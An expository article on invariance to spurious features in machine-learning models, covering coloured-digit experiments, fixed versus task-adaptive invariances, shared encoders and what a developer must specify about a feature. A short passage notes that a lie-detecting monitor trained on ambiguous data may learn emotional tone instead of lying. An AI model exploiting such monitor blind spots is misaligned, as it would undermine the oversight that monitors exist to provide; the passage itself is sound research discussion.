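# Specifying invariances to spurious features: fixed for the whole model or set for each task

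## What it means for a model to ignore a feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a machine-learning model's training data but should not affect the model's output for the task at hand. To train a model, a developer collects examples with known answers, such as photographs with labels or reviews with star ratings, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on those examples. The model can come to depend on any property of the input that reduces these errors, whether or not the developer intended it to.

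*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock thought experiment of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can get nearly everything right by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it fails on an ordinary cow standing on a beach. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a real case, in which a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so the model could use it as a clue to how common the disease was at each hospital, without using the image of the lungs.

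### Invariance, sensitivity and equivariance

Take two inputs, x and x′, that differ only in the feature the model should ignore: the same cow in the same pose, once on grass and once on sand. These two form a counterfactual pair. A model f is invariant to the feature if

f(x) = f(x′) for every counterfactual pair (x, x′).

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give essentially this definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the feature had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same, and they require f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. In one of their examples, a program classifies text as positive or negative, and its output should not change when "tasty Mexican food" is changed to "tasty Indian food".

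The definition is strict, because a single counterfactual pair on which the model's answers differ refutes the invariance. Matching answers on a thousand pairs make it more credible but don't prove it. In practice, testers report a flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs on which the model's answer changes. Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature are hard to obtain. Moving a real cow from a pasture to a beach, for example, also changes the light on the cow.

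Sensitivity is the opposite of invariance. A model is sensitive to a feature if the feature still changes the output, or if someone can still read the feature from the model's internal representation, meaning the numbers it computes between input and answer. A useful model has to be sensitive to something. A program that answers "cow" to every photograph satisfies the equation above, so a demand for invariance only makes sense alongside a demand for accuracy. The problem also arises in practice. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score higher on measures of invariance than networks that learned an invariance or had one built in.

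For some features, the output should change in step with the input, which is called equivariance. If g is a transformation such as a rotation, an equivariant model f satisfies f(gx) = g f(x). For example, when a photograph is rotated, the box that an object detector draws around the object rotates with it. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged, as when a cat-or-dog classifier gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. One model often needs both properties. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) gives the example of a model that draws boxes around brain tumours. The box should move when the tumour moves but stay where it is when only the way of acquiring the scan changes.

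### A worked example with coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small artificial task to test invariant risk minimization, their method for finding stable correlations. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and labeled each image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that reads every digit correctly can predict the final label from the digit's shape only 75% of the time.

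Next they coloured every image red or green to match its final label, with deliberate mistakes. They split the training data into two environments, which are parts of the data where the spurious correlation differs in strength. The colour was wrong for 20% of the images in one and 10% in the other, so across both it predicted the label about 85% of the time. In the test data, the colour was wrong for 90% of the images. The table shows what to expect in 400 images of each kind.

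| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both point to the right label | 255 | 30 |
| Only colour points to the right label | 85 | 10 |
| Only shape points to the right label | 45 | 270 |
| Neither points to the right label | 15 | 90 |
| **Score of a rule that follows colour** | 340 (85%) | 40 (10%) |
| **Score of a rule that follows shape** | 300 (75%) | 300 (75%) |

An algorithm that only minimises training error will follow colour, because doing so gets 40 more training images right than following shape. Combining the two clues doesn't prevent this. They conflict on 130 of the 400 training images, and colour is right on 85 of those, or 65%. The best rule for the training data therefore follows colour in every conflict, and shape affects only how confident the model is. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked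 this out for a version of the task with one bit for shape and one for colour. On a scale where 1 and −1 stand for certainty about either label, the best predictor outputs a score of about 0.89 when the clues agree and 0.31 in colour's favour when they conflict. Its answer is wrong 90% of the time at test.

Real networks scored close to the calculated accuracies. With ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues got 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. The training figure is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network also memorised some individual images. A network given only greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test.

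The greyscale network looks worse than the one that relies on colour until the colours change. A developer who tested both on fresh images from the training environments would pick the network that relies on colour, and would be right to if future images resembled those environments. The reason to ignore colour is therefore an expectation about the future. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

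### The same images with a different question

Now suppose the task is to name the colour of the ink. The model should then ignore the digit's shape, so a counterfactual pair consists of two different digits in the same ink, rather than one digit in two inks as before.

Shape also predicts the new answer in the training data. The rows of the table in which shape and colour agree add up to 270 of the 400 training images, or 67.5%, but only 120 of the 400 test images, or 30%. So shape now fully meets the definition of a spurious feature. Ordinary training would probably still work, since the ink colour is visible and gives the answer without error. The greyscale design worked for the first task, but on this one, with the same digits, the network can use only shape. It could therefore reach at most 67.5% in training, and the rule it learned there would score about 30% on the test.

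Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. Veitch and colleagues develop a causal theory of how such dependencies arise, but they say each analyst must judge whether a dependency is spurious for a particular use. Their example is a model that uses the text of a film review to predict how much the reviewer liked the film. Whether it is reasonable to let the film's genre influence the prediction depends on what the prediction is for.

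Statistics has a stricter definition, that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found causal definitions in only 12. Many more papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected to correlations that do social or ethical harm (80) or that a human would not use (53), and some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that the label "spurious" mostly reflects what the developer or user intends. Their example is a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The official label is "tench", a kind of fish, and "angler" is not among the thousand available labels, so the person counts as background but would be the subject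 under a different set of labels.

Once someone has fixed the task and the conditions of use, the colour rule's 10% score is a matter of fact. Choosing the task and conditions takes judgement, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to new data seldom say which new data they mean. Lopez-Paz (2026) similarly argues in *Against All Likelihood* that any claim of invariance is incomplete until one says under which changes it holds. He adds that today people mostly choose these changes for the model, through the data they select, alter or synthesise for training.

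### For the whole model, for each task or for each input

A model that performs one task can have a single list of features to ignore. Many models perform several tasks, so the developer has to decide which tasks each feature should be ignored for.

A **fixed invariance** is one that the developer sets during training and that holds for every task and input. For example, the cat-or-dog classifier can always ignore whether a photograph is mirrored, because mirroring doesn't change which animal it shows and the classifier never has to report which way the animal was facing.

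When a model has to recognise several kinds of thing, whether it should ignore colour can depend on the kind. According to *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020), invariance to colour generally seems to help a model sort animals into broad classes, but it can hurt on many categories of flowers and birds, where colour may distinguish one species from another. Ignoring rotation can help with certain flowers but may hurt with animals. A photo app that identifies both pets and garden flowers therefore has no good fixed setting for either feature, and the invariance needs to be set for each task.

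Whether a model should ignore a feature can vary between inputs, even within a single task. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, give an example from object recognition. A badly blurred keyboard looks like a white blob on its own but is easy to recognise in a picture of an office, so a model should use the background. It should ignore the background when a sharp butterfly appears somewhere unusual. They trained 340 image models on two datasets and tested each model on clear objects against random backgrounds and on corrupted objects against their usual backgrounds. Models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 in the two datasets. A model that does well on both is selective, meaning that it uses a feature when it is informative and resists it when it is misleading.

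A **task-adaptive invariance** is an invariance that a developer or user can switch on or off for a task or an input without retraining the whole model. How feasible this is depends partly on where in the model the invariance is located.

### In the input, the representation or the answer

The most direct way to make a model ignore a feature is to remove it from the input. Converting images to greyscale does this for colour, and it is completely reliable because two images that differ only in hue, with the same brightness everywhere, become identical. The model also cannot recover the lost colour. Lopez-Paz compares this to learning about the world from a greyscale television, whose viewer never finds out that colour exists. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that developers could guarantee invariance to hue by converting every image to greyscale, but commonly don't because many later tasks need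 colour. A developer can convert the images for one task and leave them in colour for another, provided the model can handle both kinds.

The model can instead remove the feature from its internal representation. Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor f₁, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a classifier f₂, which turns the representation into an answer, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). If f₁ produces the same numbers for both members of a counterfactual pair, f₂ must give the same answer for both. This holds for every task later built on that representation, which helps with recognising the digit but makes it impossible to name the ink colour reliably. The guarantee also requires exact invariance, which Kvinge and colleagues found that networks generally don't achieve. Even a trace of colour information left in the representation may affect the answer.

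The whole model can also be invariant when its representation is not, since f₂ may give colour no weight. *SplitJEPA* (2026) deliberately uses this difference by dividing the representation into an invariant part and a variant part. In its robotics example, a change of camera position or lighting does not affect a predictor that uses only the invariant part, as long as the change does not also alter what matters for the task. Other predictors can still use the variant part if their tasks require it. One way to let invariance differ between tasks is therefore to keep a feature in the representation and control its use later in the model. The risk is that later training could make the model use the feature again in tasks where it should be ignored.

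Whether a model's answer is invariant also depends on whether "answer" means the label or the score behind it. Kamath and colleagues consider a version of the digit task in which shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. In this version, ordinary training produces a model whose label always follows shape, so changing the ink colour never changes the label. But the score falls from 0.94 to 0.45 when colour disagrees with shape. The model is therefore invariant to colour for a user who reads only the label, but not for one who relies on the score, such as a hospital using similar scores to decide which scans a doctor should check.

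## Deciding whether one fixed set of invariances will serve

A developer can safely make the whole model invariant to a feature only if none of the model's tasks need that feature, because later parts of a model cannot use information that an earlier, shared part has discarded. To choose which invariances to fix, the developer lists the tasks the model will perform and identifies which differences between inputs don't matter for each one. The shared representation can discard only the differences that don't matter for any task, so adding a task never makes more invariances safe and may rule some out.

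### The inputs that every task treats alike

Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, supply the mathematics for this rule. They wanted to compress data that only algorithms will read, and asked how much of each input one has to store so that no task in a whole family suffers. They write x ~ x′ for two inputs that the user regards as equivalent, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy. A task with answer Y belongs to the family if

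p(Y | x) = p(Y | x′) whenever x ~ x′,

so equivalent inputs always have the same probability of each answer. The relation sorts all possible inputs into groups. A function M that gives every group its own name, and records nothing else about the input, is a maximal invariant. Storing M(x) is enough for every task in the family, and it takes

H[M(X)] = H[X] − H[X | M(X)] bits on average.

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. The last term is the average number of bits saved by not recording which member of its group the input was.

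Dubois and colleagues start from an equivalence and ask which tasks respect it. A developer usually has the tasks first and can derive the equivalence from them. Two inputs are equivalent for task t, written x ~ₜ x′, if p(Yₜ | x) = p(Yₜ | x′). A shared representation merges two inputs when it gives them the same numbers. It can merge x and x′ without loss only if x ~ₜ x′ for every task t, so the combined relation is the intersection of the separate ones. If the representation merges two inputs that some task distinguishes, any predictor built on it must give both the same probabilities for that task, which will be wrong for at least one of them. If it merges only inputs that no task distinguishes, it still determines the right probabilities for every task.

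Suppose that one task on the coloured digits is to read the digit and the other is to name the ink colour, and that all twenty combinations of ten digits and two inks are equally common. Neither task depends on handwriting style, so the representation can discard all variation in it.

| Task | Groups to keep apart | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the digit | 10 | 3.32 |
| Name the ink | 2 | 1.00 |
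| Both | 20 | 4.32 |

A colour-invariant encoder (the part of the model that turns the input into a representation) keeps 3.32 bits of information and discards the 1 bit that gives the ink colour. This doesn't affect the first task, but a classifier built on the encoder for the second task can only guess the ink colour and will be right half the time.

The loss of information looks smaller when the digit hints at the ink colour, as in the training data that Arjovsky and colleagues built. A classifier can guess the colour from the digit and be right 67.5% of the time, so a colour-invariant encoder loses only 0.91 bits per image. In their test data, the same guesses are right only 30% of the time. Made with the same confidence, they have an average log loss of 1.31 bits per image, compared with 1 bit for giving both colours equal probability.

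When a task conflicts with an invariance, the developer can sometimes keep part of the invariance. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a sequence of coin flips. If no task depends on the order of the flips, the encoder can keep just the number of heads, which for 1,000 flips takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. If a new task asks how the first flip landed, full invariance to order is no longer safe, but the encoder can still merge sequences that have the same first flip and the same number of heads, which takes about 7 bits. Similarly, a photo app might discard the colour of the lighting but keep the colour of the petals.

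Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, reach a related result by looking for one task so fine-grained that its answer determines the answers to all the others. For instance, an animal's breed determines whether it is a cat or a dog. They prove that if a representation's predictions on the fine-grained task don't change with an image's style, such as its background or lighting, neither do its predictions on the coarser tasks. The proof assumes that style is irrelevant to all these tasks. Nobody can observe style directly, and Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that developers implicitly define it when they choose which alterations to train against. The theorem guarantees nothing for tasks the developers didn't consider when making that choice.

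### Evidence that real tasks conflict

Whether this choice matters in practice depends on how often tasks need opposite invariances. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) is the most direct test, and it used an image encoder that was standard at the time. It studied contrastive learning, in which a developer trains an encoder on photographs without labels. The training algorithm makes two altered copies of each photograph and adjusts the encoder until copies of the same photograph have similar representations and different photographs have different ones. These alterations are called augmentations, and the encoder learns to ignore what they change.

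They trained the same network three times on ImageNet: once with only crops and mirror flips, once with only colour changes and blur, and once with all of these. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear predictor to its outputs for each new task. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and R² (the share of the variation in position that the predictor explains) for the others.

| Task | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | All augmentations | Untrained network |
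|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming flowers | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Naming common objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Locating facial landmarks (300W) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Locating facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Estimating body pose | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

On the flowers and the 300W faces, the wrong invariance left a trained encoder no better than a network with random weights. The gaps on the other tasks are smaller, and the two specialised encoders barely differ on body pose. So whether two tasks conflict depends on the particular pair, and a developer can't infer it just from one task being about "what" and the other about "where". The usual mixture of augmentations did best on both recognition tasks but much worse on 300W than an encoder that had never trained on crops. Ericsson and Gouk suspect that researchers had tuned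 the mixture to recognition benchmarks.

The encoders were only partly invariant. On computer-generated scenes, a more flexible predictor could still recover an object's colour from the encoder trained to ignore colour, with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the encoder trained on crops and flips. For the spotlight's colour, the figures were 0.22 and 0.91. Some of the information needed for a later task may therefore remain, but the developer has no guarantee of how much.

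An encoder can also acquire a harmful invariance that nobody specified. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pasted small pictures of objects at random onto photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and cars. They trained one model to classify the photographs and another to classify the pasted objects, then froze each representation and retrained only the last layer for the other task. The model trained on the photographs scored 97% on the photographs but 15% on the objects, where guessing would give 10%. The model trained on the objects scored 100% on the objects and 13% on the photographs.

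Lack of practice with the objects doesn't explain this. A third model, trained on the same photographs without the pasted objects, had never learned to ignore them, and it reached 56% on the objects after the same retraining. Its representation also moved more when the object changed, by 0.21 on one measure, compared with 0.08 for the model trained with the objects present. Speicher and colleagues also found that irrelevant objects in only a few of the training images made a model significantly more invariant to them. A developer who trains an encoder on one task and offers it for general use has therefore already chosen some invariances, whether or not they wrote any down.

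In experiments on synthetic images, matching the model's invariances to those of the later task usually mattered more than changing the network design or raising the number of training images from 1,000 to 500,000. On CIFAR images, the effect of matching was closer to that of the other factors, and sometimes smaller than that of more data. Retraining the whole model on plenty of data for the new task also reduced the advantage of matching. Fixed invariances are therefore most limiting for someone who uses a frozen encoder and has few examples of their own.

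Image researchers still regard the conflict as open. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) is motivated by the problem that strict invariance can discard colour and location, and *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) by the same problem with orientation and texture. *Position* (2026), a paper on the human assumptions hidden in learning from unlabelled images, gives perhaps the clearest example. Mirroring a photograph rarely changes the object it shows, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

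### When the right choice changes from one input to the next

A list of tasks isn't always enough to choose the invariances, because the right choice can also change between inputs to the same task, as it does for the blurred keyboard and the sharp butterfly. Ying and colleagues note that people handle both cases, and propose that a model could too if it gave the object a large weight and the background a small one, so that the background works as a tie-breaker.

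Standard methods for removing spurious features push the model away from this balance. Ying and colleagues tested five, including invariant risk minimization, and all five improved recognition on random backgrounds. But on one dataset all five did significantly worse than ordinary training at recognising corrupted objects in their usual settings, and four did worse on the other dataset, which testing only on random backgrounds would have missed.

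Their own remedy adds two kinds of training image. Some show an object on a random background, which discourages the model from relying on the setting. Others show only a background, labelled with its name, which stops the model from discarding background information. On objects pasted over coloured backgrounds, accuracy with random backgrounds rose from 29.1% under ordinary training to 43.0%, but accuracy on corrupted objects fell from 95.2% to 92.0%. On objects pasted into real scenes, both rose slightly, from 35.4% to 36.8% with random backgrounds and from 71.9% to 73.9% on corrupted objects, so a model can improve on one test without getting worse on the other.

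In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) ask when a model can safely use an unstable feature in a new environment without labels. Their method uses a stable feature to learn how the unstable one relates to the label there. For the coloured digits, it works as follows.

First, the model learns from the training environments to predict the label from shape alone. In the new environment, this shape classifier guesses a label Ŷ for each unlabelled image. A second classifier then learns how often each ink colour goes with each guess. The guesses contain errors, but the model can estimate their accuracy. If they are right with probability ε₀ when the true label is 0 and ε₁ when it is 1, the corrected probability is

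Pr(Y = 1 | colour) = (Pr(Ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

In the test data, shape is right 75% of the time. Suppose that red went with label 1 in training. Among the red test images, the shape classifier guesses 1 on 30%, so the formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. The model has worked out, without seeing a label, that red now means label 1 only 10% of the time. (Eastwood and colleagues use the shape classifier's probabilities instead of its plain guesses, which leads to the same answer.)

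The last step is to add the two features' log-odds and subtract the overall log-odds of label 1, which is zero when the labels are balanced. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). For a red image whose shape suggests label 1, shape contributes +1.10 and colour −2.20. The sum is −1.10, which corresponds to a 25% chance of label 1, so the model predicts 0 despite the shape.

In their experiment, the adapted model scored 88.1% on the test, compared with 70.6% before adaptation and 72.1% for a network given only greyscale images. A network trained on labelled data from the test environment scored 89.9%. Ignoring colour protected the model from the reversal but left its score about 18 points lower than it could have been.

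The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The relationship between shape and label must be the same in the new environment as in training.
- Shape must tell the model at least something about the label there.
- Once the label is known, shape and colour must carry no further information about each other.
- The shape classifier's probabilities must be accurate, so that it is right on 75% of the images for which it reports 75% confidence.
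- The developer needs enough unlabelled data from the new environment, so a single image from an unfamiliar hospital would not do.

Eastwood and colleagues think the need for a stable classifier with accurate probabilities is perhaps the greatest practical obstacle. The third condition may be stricter than necessary, since the method still reached 88.6% on an artificial dataset that violated it. Gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, which tests whether a model trained on some styles of picture can recognise objects in another style, adaptation added 2 to 3 points. On a collection of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

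A fixed formula that adds log-odds can also treat a blurred keyboard and a sharp butterfly differently. When the object is too blurred to identify, its log-odds are near zero and the background determines the answer, but a sharp object's log-odds are large enough to outweigh an unusual background. This works only if the model becomes less confident as the object becomes less clear. Answer length poses a similar problem for models that grade other models' answers, since some prompts call for a long answer and others don't.

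### Reasons to fix the invariance anyway

Some features have no legitimate use in any of the tasks being considered, so the points above don't show that adaptive invariance is the better default. The metal token in the chest X-rays is one such feature, at least for a model that only diagnoses disease. Every diagnostic task can treat scans that differ only in the token's position as equivalent, so removing the token passes the intersection test, and the invariance doesn't need to vary by task.

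Protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, need more care. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a paper about conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness and accuracy, describes each of these aims except accuracy as a demand for invariance to some kind of change. In one example, changing "he" to "she" in a prompt for a recommendation letter should leave the substance of the letter the same. But the paper also counts sex-dependent disease risk as a legitimate influence on a medical prediction. It cites Google's Gemini as a case of overcorrection, in which efforts to make the model's output more diverse led to historically inaccurate results. It proposes "selective invariance", which blocks the routes by which an attribute influences the answer unfairly and leaves the others open. Someone has to decide which routes are unfair. A fixed rule is simpler and probably right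 for a company whose model only writes letters, but it isn't right for a general assistant, because the same attribute is irrelevant to the letter and relevant to the diagnosis.

A fixed rule also has fewer ways to fail. If the feature has been removed from the input, a misjudged instruction or faulty detector can't restore it. An adaptive system has to work out which setting it is in, and it may rely on assumptions that a fixed rule doesn't need. Eastwood and colleagues compared their method with ACTIR, an earlier method also designed to adapt its use of unstable features. ACTIR assumes that the label causes the features. On an artificial dataset where one of the features caused the label instead, ACTIR scored 43.5%, while invariant risk minimization, which only looks for a fixed invariance, scored 69.6%. This is only one dataset, but developers should expect this kind of failure when the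 adaptive part of a system makes wrong assumptions about the data.

Besides the accuracy that a correct built-in symmetry can add, fixed invariances have benefits for training and storage. Dubois and colleagues used them to build an image compressor that needed less than a thousandth of the storage of JPEG on ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy on the later classification tasks. Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, object that training for invariance discards information by construction, but their own experiments show how much it contributes. They took DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images, and removed its augmentations (the alterations it makes to training images) one group at a time. Removing all the augmentations except cropping reduced accuracy from 24.6% to 16.4%. Removing random crops as well reduced it to 0.8%, and the encoder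 collapsed, giving every image nearly the same representation.

Their alternative, which learns from the changes between successive video frames, avoids these invariances. It scored 8.8% on the same measure, although it came close to DINO at labelling the regions of a scene. They also found that the best strength for such assumptions fell as the amount of data grew. Hiding 30% of each image during training was more than 12 points worse than hiding 50% when they used a thousandth of the data, but slightly better when they used all of it. A developer with little data therefore has more reason to accept a fixed invariance, even an imperfect one.

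### Keeping the feature and giving each task its own head

Another way to resolve the conflict is to train an encoder that keeps all features and give each task its own head, a small final classifier that selects which features to use. This encoder needs no internal switch, unlike one whose invariances can be adjusted for each task.

Ericsson and Gouk joined the outputs of their three encoders and fitted a linear predictor for each task. The average score over six tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the encoder trained on all augmentations and 0.69 for three separately trained copies of that encoder joined together. About half of the gain over a single encoder might therefore have come from size, but on the 300W faces the mixture was clearly better than the three copies, at 0.65 against 0.52. On flowers, the extra features lowered the score. Joining just the two specialised encoders gave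 0.68, while the better of them scored 0.74 alone.

When tasks share an encoder, a feature that one task needs can be a spurious shortcut for another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model that learns both to recognise cows and to name the scene. Because the encoder has to represent the pasture for the scene task, the cow head can learn to rely on the pasture too.

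Hu and colleagues proved this for a simple case with two yes-or-no tasks that depend on separate factors. If the two answers agree in more than half or less than half of the training examples, the best predictor for each task gives some weight to the other task's factor. Even when the answers are unrelated, a predictor trained on limited data gives that factor some weight by chance. They then trained neural networks on two artificial datasets in which the link between the tasks changed after training. They measured reliance on the wrong factors as the share of the output's sensitivity to small changes that came from the other task's factors.

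| | Separate models | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated variables: reliance on the wrong factors | 0.128 | 0.246 |
| Simulated variables: accuracy on new data | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| Pairs of digits: reliance on the wrong factors | 0.261 | 0.328 |
| Pairs of digits: accuracy on new data | 87.4% | 84.6% |

Training accuracy was slightly higher with the shared encoder in both cases, so the networks had not simply run out of capacity, and training scores alone would not have revealed the problem. In the second dataset, the head for the right-hand digit put more weight on the pixels on the left. The losses are under 3 points, but these are small networks on tasks built for the purpose, and a stronger link between tasks could cause larger losses.

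Separate heads therefore solve the problem of lost information, but each head can still rely on spurious features, so the developer has to train each one to ignore what it shouldn't use. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a general pretrained model with a suitable penalty can separate the variables relevant to a task from the irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training, without such a penalty, can't be relied on to do this.

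### Questions that settle the choice

1. Can the developer name every task that will use the representation? If other people will build on it later, the only features safe to remove are those that no legitimate task could need.
2. Does any task on the list need the feature? If none does, a fixed invariance is the simplest choice. If one does, the feature has to stay available to that task.
3. Within a single task, does the feature help on inputs where the better evidence is weak? If so, full invariance will lower accuracy on those inputs.
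4. What would tell the model which case it is in? It could be the name of the task, the model's own uncertainty or a batch of unlabelled data from a new site. If there is no dependable signal, adapting is a gamble.
5. Which mistake costs more? Where wrongly using the feature could do serious harm and ignoring it would cost a few points of accuracy, the developer should fix the invariance even though some inputs would be better off without it.

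## What must be known about the feature to be ignored

After a developer decides which features a task should ignore, the training algorithm needs information that identifies them. This could be a program that recolours any image, a label for the feature on each example, or a sentence naming the feature. Training examples with correct answers don't provide this information on their own, however many there are.

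### Why the training data can't settle it

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe two processes that both produce exactly the same mix of training images as the coloured digits.

In the first, which Arjovsky and colleagues used, shape is equally reliable in both environments and the reliability of colour varies, so colour is spurious. In the second, the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments, and someone then chooses a digit that matches the label 80% of the time in environment A and 70% in environment B, so shape is spurious. The table shows what to expect from 200 images in each environment.

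| | Colour spurious, A | Colour spurious, B | Shape spurious, A | Shape spurious, B | A and B pooled, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 120 | 135 | 136 | 119 | 255 |
| Only colour matches | 40 | 45 | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Only shape matches | 30 | 15 | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Neither matches | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| **Colour matches in total** | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| **Shape matches in total** | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% | 75% |

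An algorithm that receives only the pooled images can't distinguish the two processes. Any model it produces will rely on a spurious feature in at least one of the two cases, unless the model ignores both features. If the algorithm also receives the environment each image came from, it can identify the stable feature as the one whose percentage stays the same in the last two rows.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any distribution of inputs and labels that such a process can generate, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that is spurious in the first process. This holds even if the whole distribution is known, so collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help.

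They also built the second version of the digits and tested several methods on both. EIIL, which infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% when colour was spurious but 17.8% when shape was. Ordinary training did the opposite, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. Invariant risk minimization, which used the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL did well on the original digits because it assumes that an ordinary model will rely on the spurious feature, which is true there.

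The strength of a feature's association with the label doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In a collection of films labelled by genre, conspicuous features of appearance and setting revealed more about the label than several features that were mostly relevant to the task.

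*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models trained on people's choices between answers. Its theorems and experiments suggest that such a model learns to give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even with infinite data and no mistaken choices.

### What a model learns when nobody tells it

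A model trained on ambiguous data still learns some rule, and in recent experiments that rule was fairly predictable. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two ways, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language rather than by whether they were code.

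The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They found that they could give each feature a strength, a single number like a chess player's Elo rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will follow and how firmly. The strengths predicted the winner in pairs left out of the calculation 92.4% of the time. For linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representation, the figure was 96.5%.

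Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. For example, if a developer trains a monitor to detect lies, and the lies in the training data also happen to be less emotional than the true passages, the monitor will probably detect emotional tone instead.

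A feature's strength depends partly on the training method and sometimes on the direction of the correlation. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to detect mood, but it learned to detect confidence when the moods were swapped. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same answer. Other language models wrote and checked most of the passages, so mislabelled passages may have affected the results, but the overall pattern looks too regular for mislabelling to explain.

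*Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* describes conditions under which strongly correlated causes of the label keep a model from learning spurious cues, so that ordinary training produces a model that relies almost entirely on the causes. Its theory covers a simplified transformer (the network design behind most language models) and a minimal chain of causes.

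Some methods use these tendencies to work without any information about the feature. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) separates typical from atypical examples by how they cluster in the model's representation. Its theorem applies only if the spurious feature is strong enough, and the method skips any class in which it finds no such split. Such methods replace knowledge about the feature with an assumption about its strength. That assumption may be reasonable for image backgrounds, but a developer can't check it from the same undivided data.

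### Seven kinds of knowledge

The table lists what a person can specify about the feature, from most to least demanding. If the model's invariances differ between tasks, the person must supply most of this knowledge again for each task, and the model also needs a signal indicating which task it is doing.

| Knowledge | What a person supplies | What it permits | What changes if the invariance is set per task |
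|---|---|---|---|
| A computable transformation | A program that changes the feature in any input and leaves the rest alone | Unlimited counterfactual pairs, and in some cases exact invariance | A list of programs for each task, plus a task signal |
| Counterfactual pairs | Some pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature | Training the model to treat both members alike, and measuring its flip rate | New pairs for each task, plus a task signal |
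| Feature labels | The feature's value on each example, or on a representative subset | Balancing the groups, or penalising dependence on the feature | The values can be reused, but the groups must be formed again; plus a task signal |
| Environments | A division of the data into parts where the spurious correlation differs | Looking for features whose relation to the label is stable, without naming the spurious one | A division that exposes each task's spurious features, plus a task signal |
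| The feature's name | A sentence saying what to ignore | Instructing a language model, or asking another model to make pairs or labels | A new sentence for each task, which can itself be the signal |
| A few examples of the task | Some inputs with right answers, including ones where the features conflict | Inferring which features matter | New examples for each task, which can also be the signal |
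| Nothing | Only the original training data | Whatever rule the data and training method favour | No deliberate way to vary the invariance |

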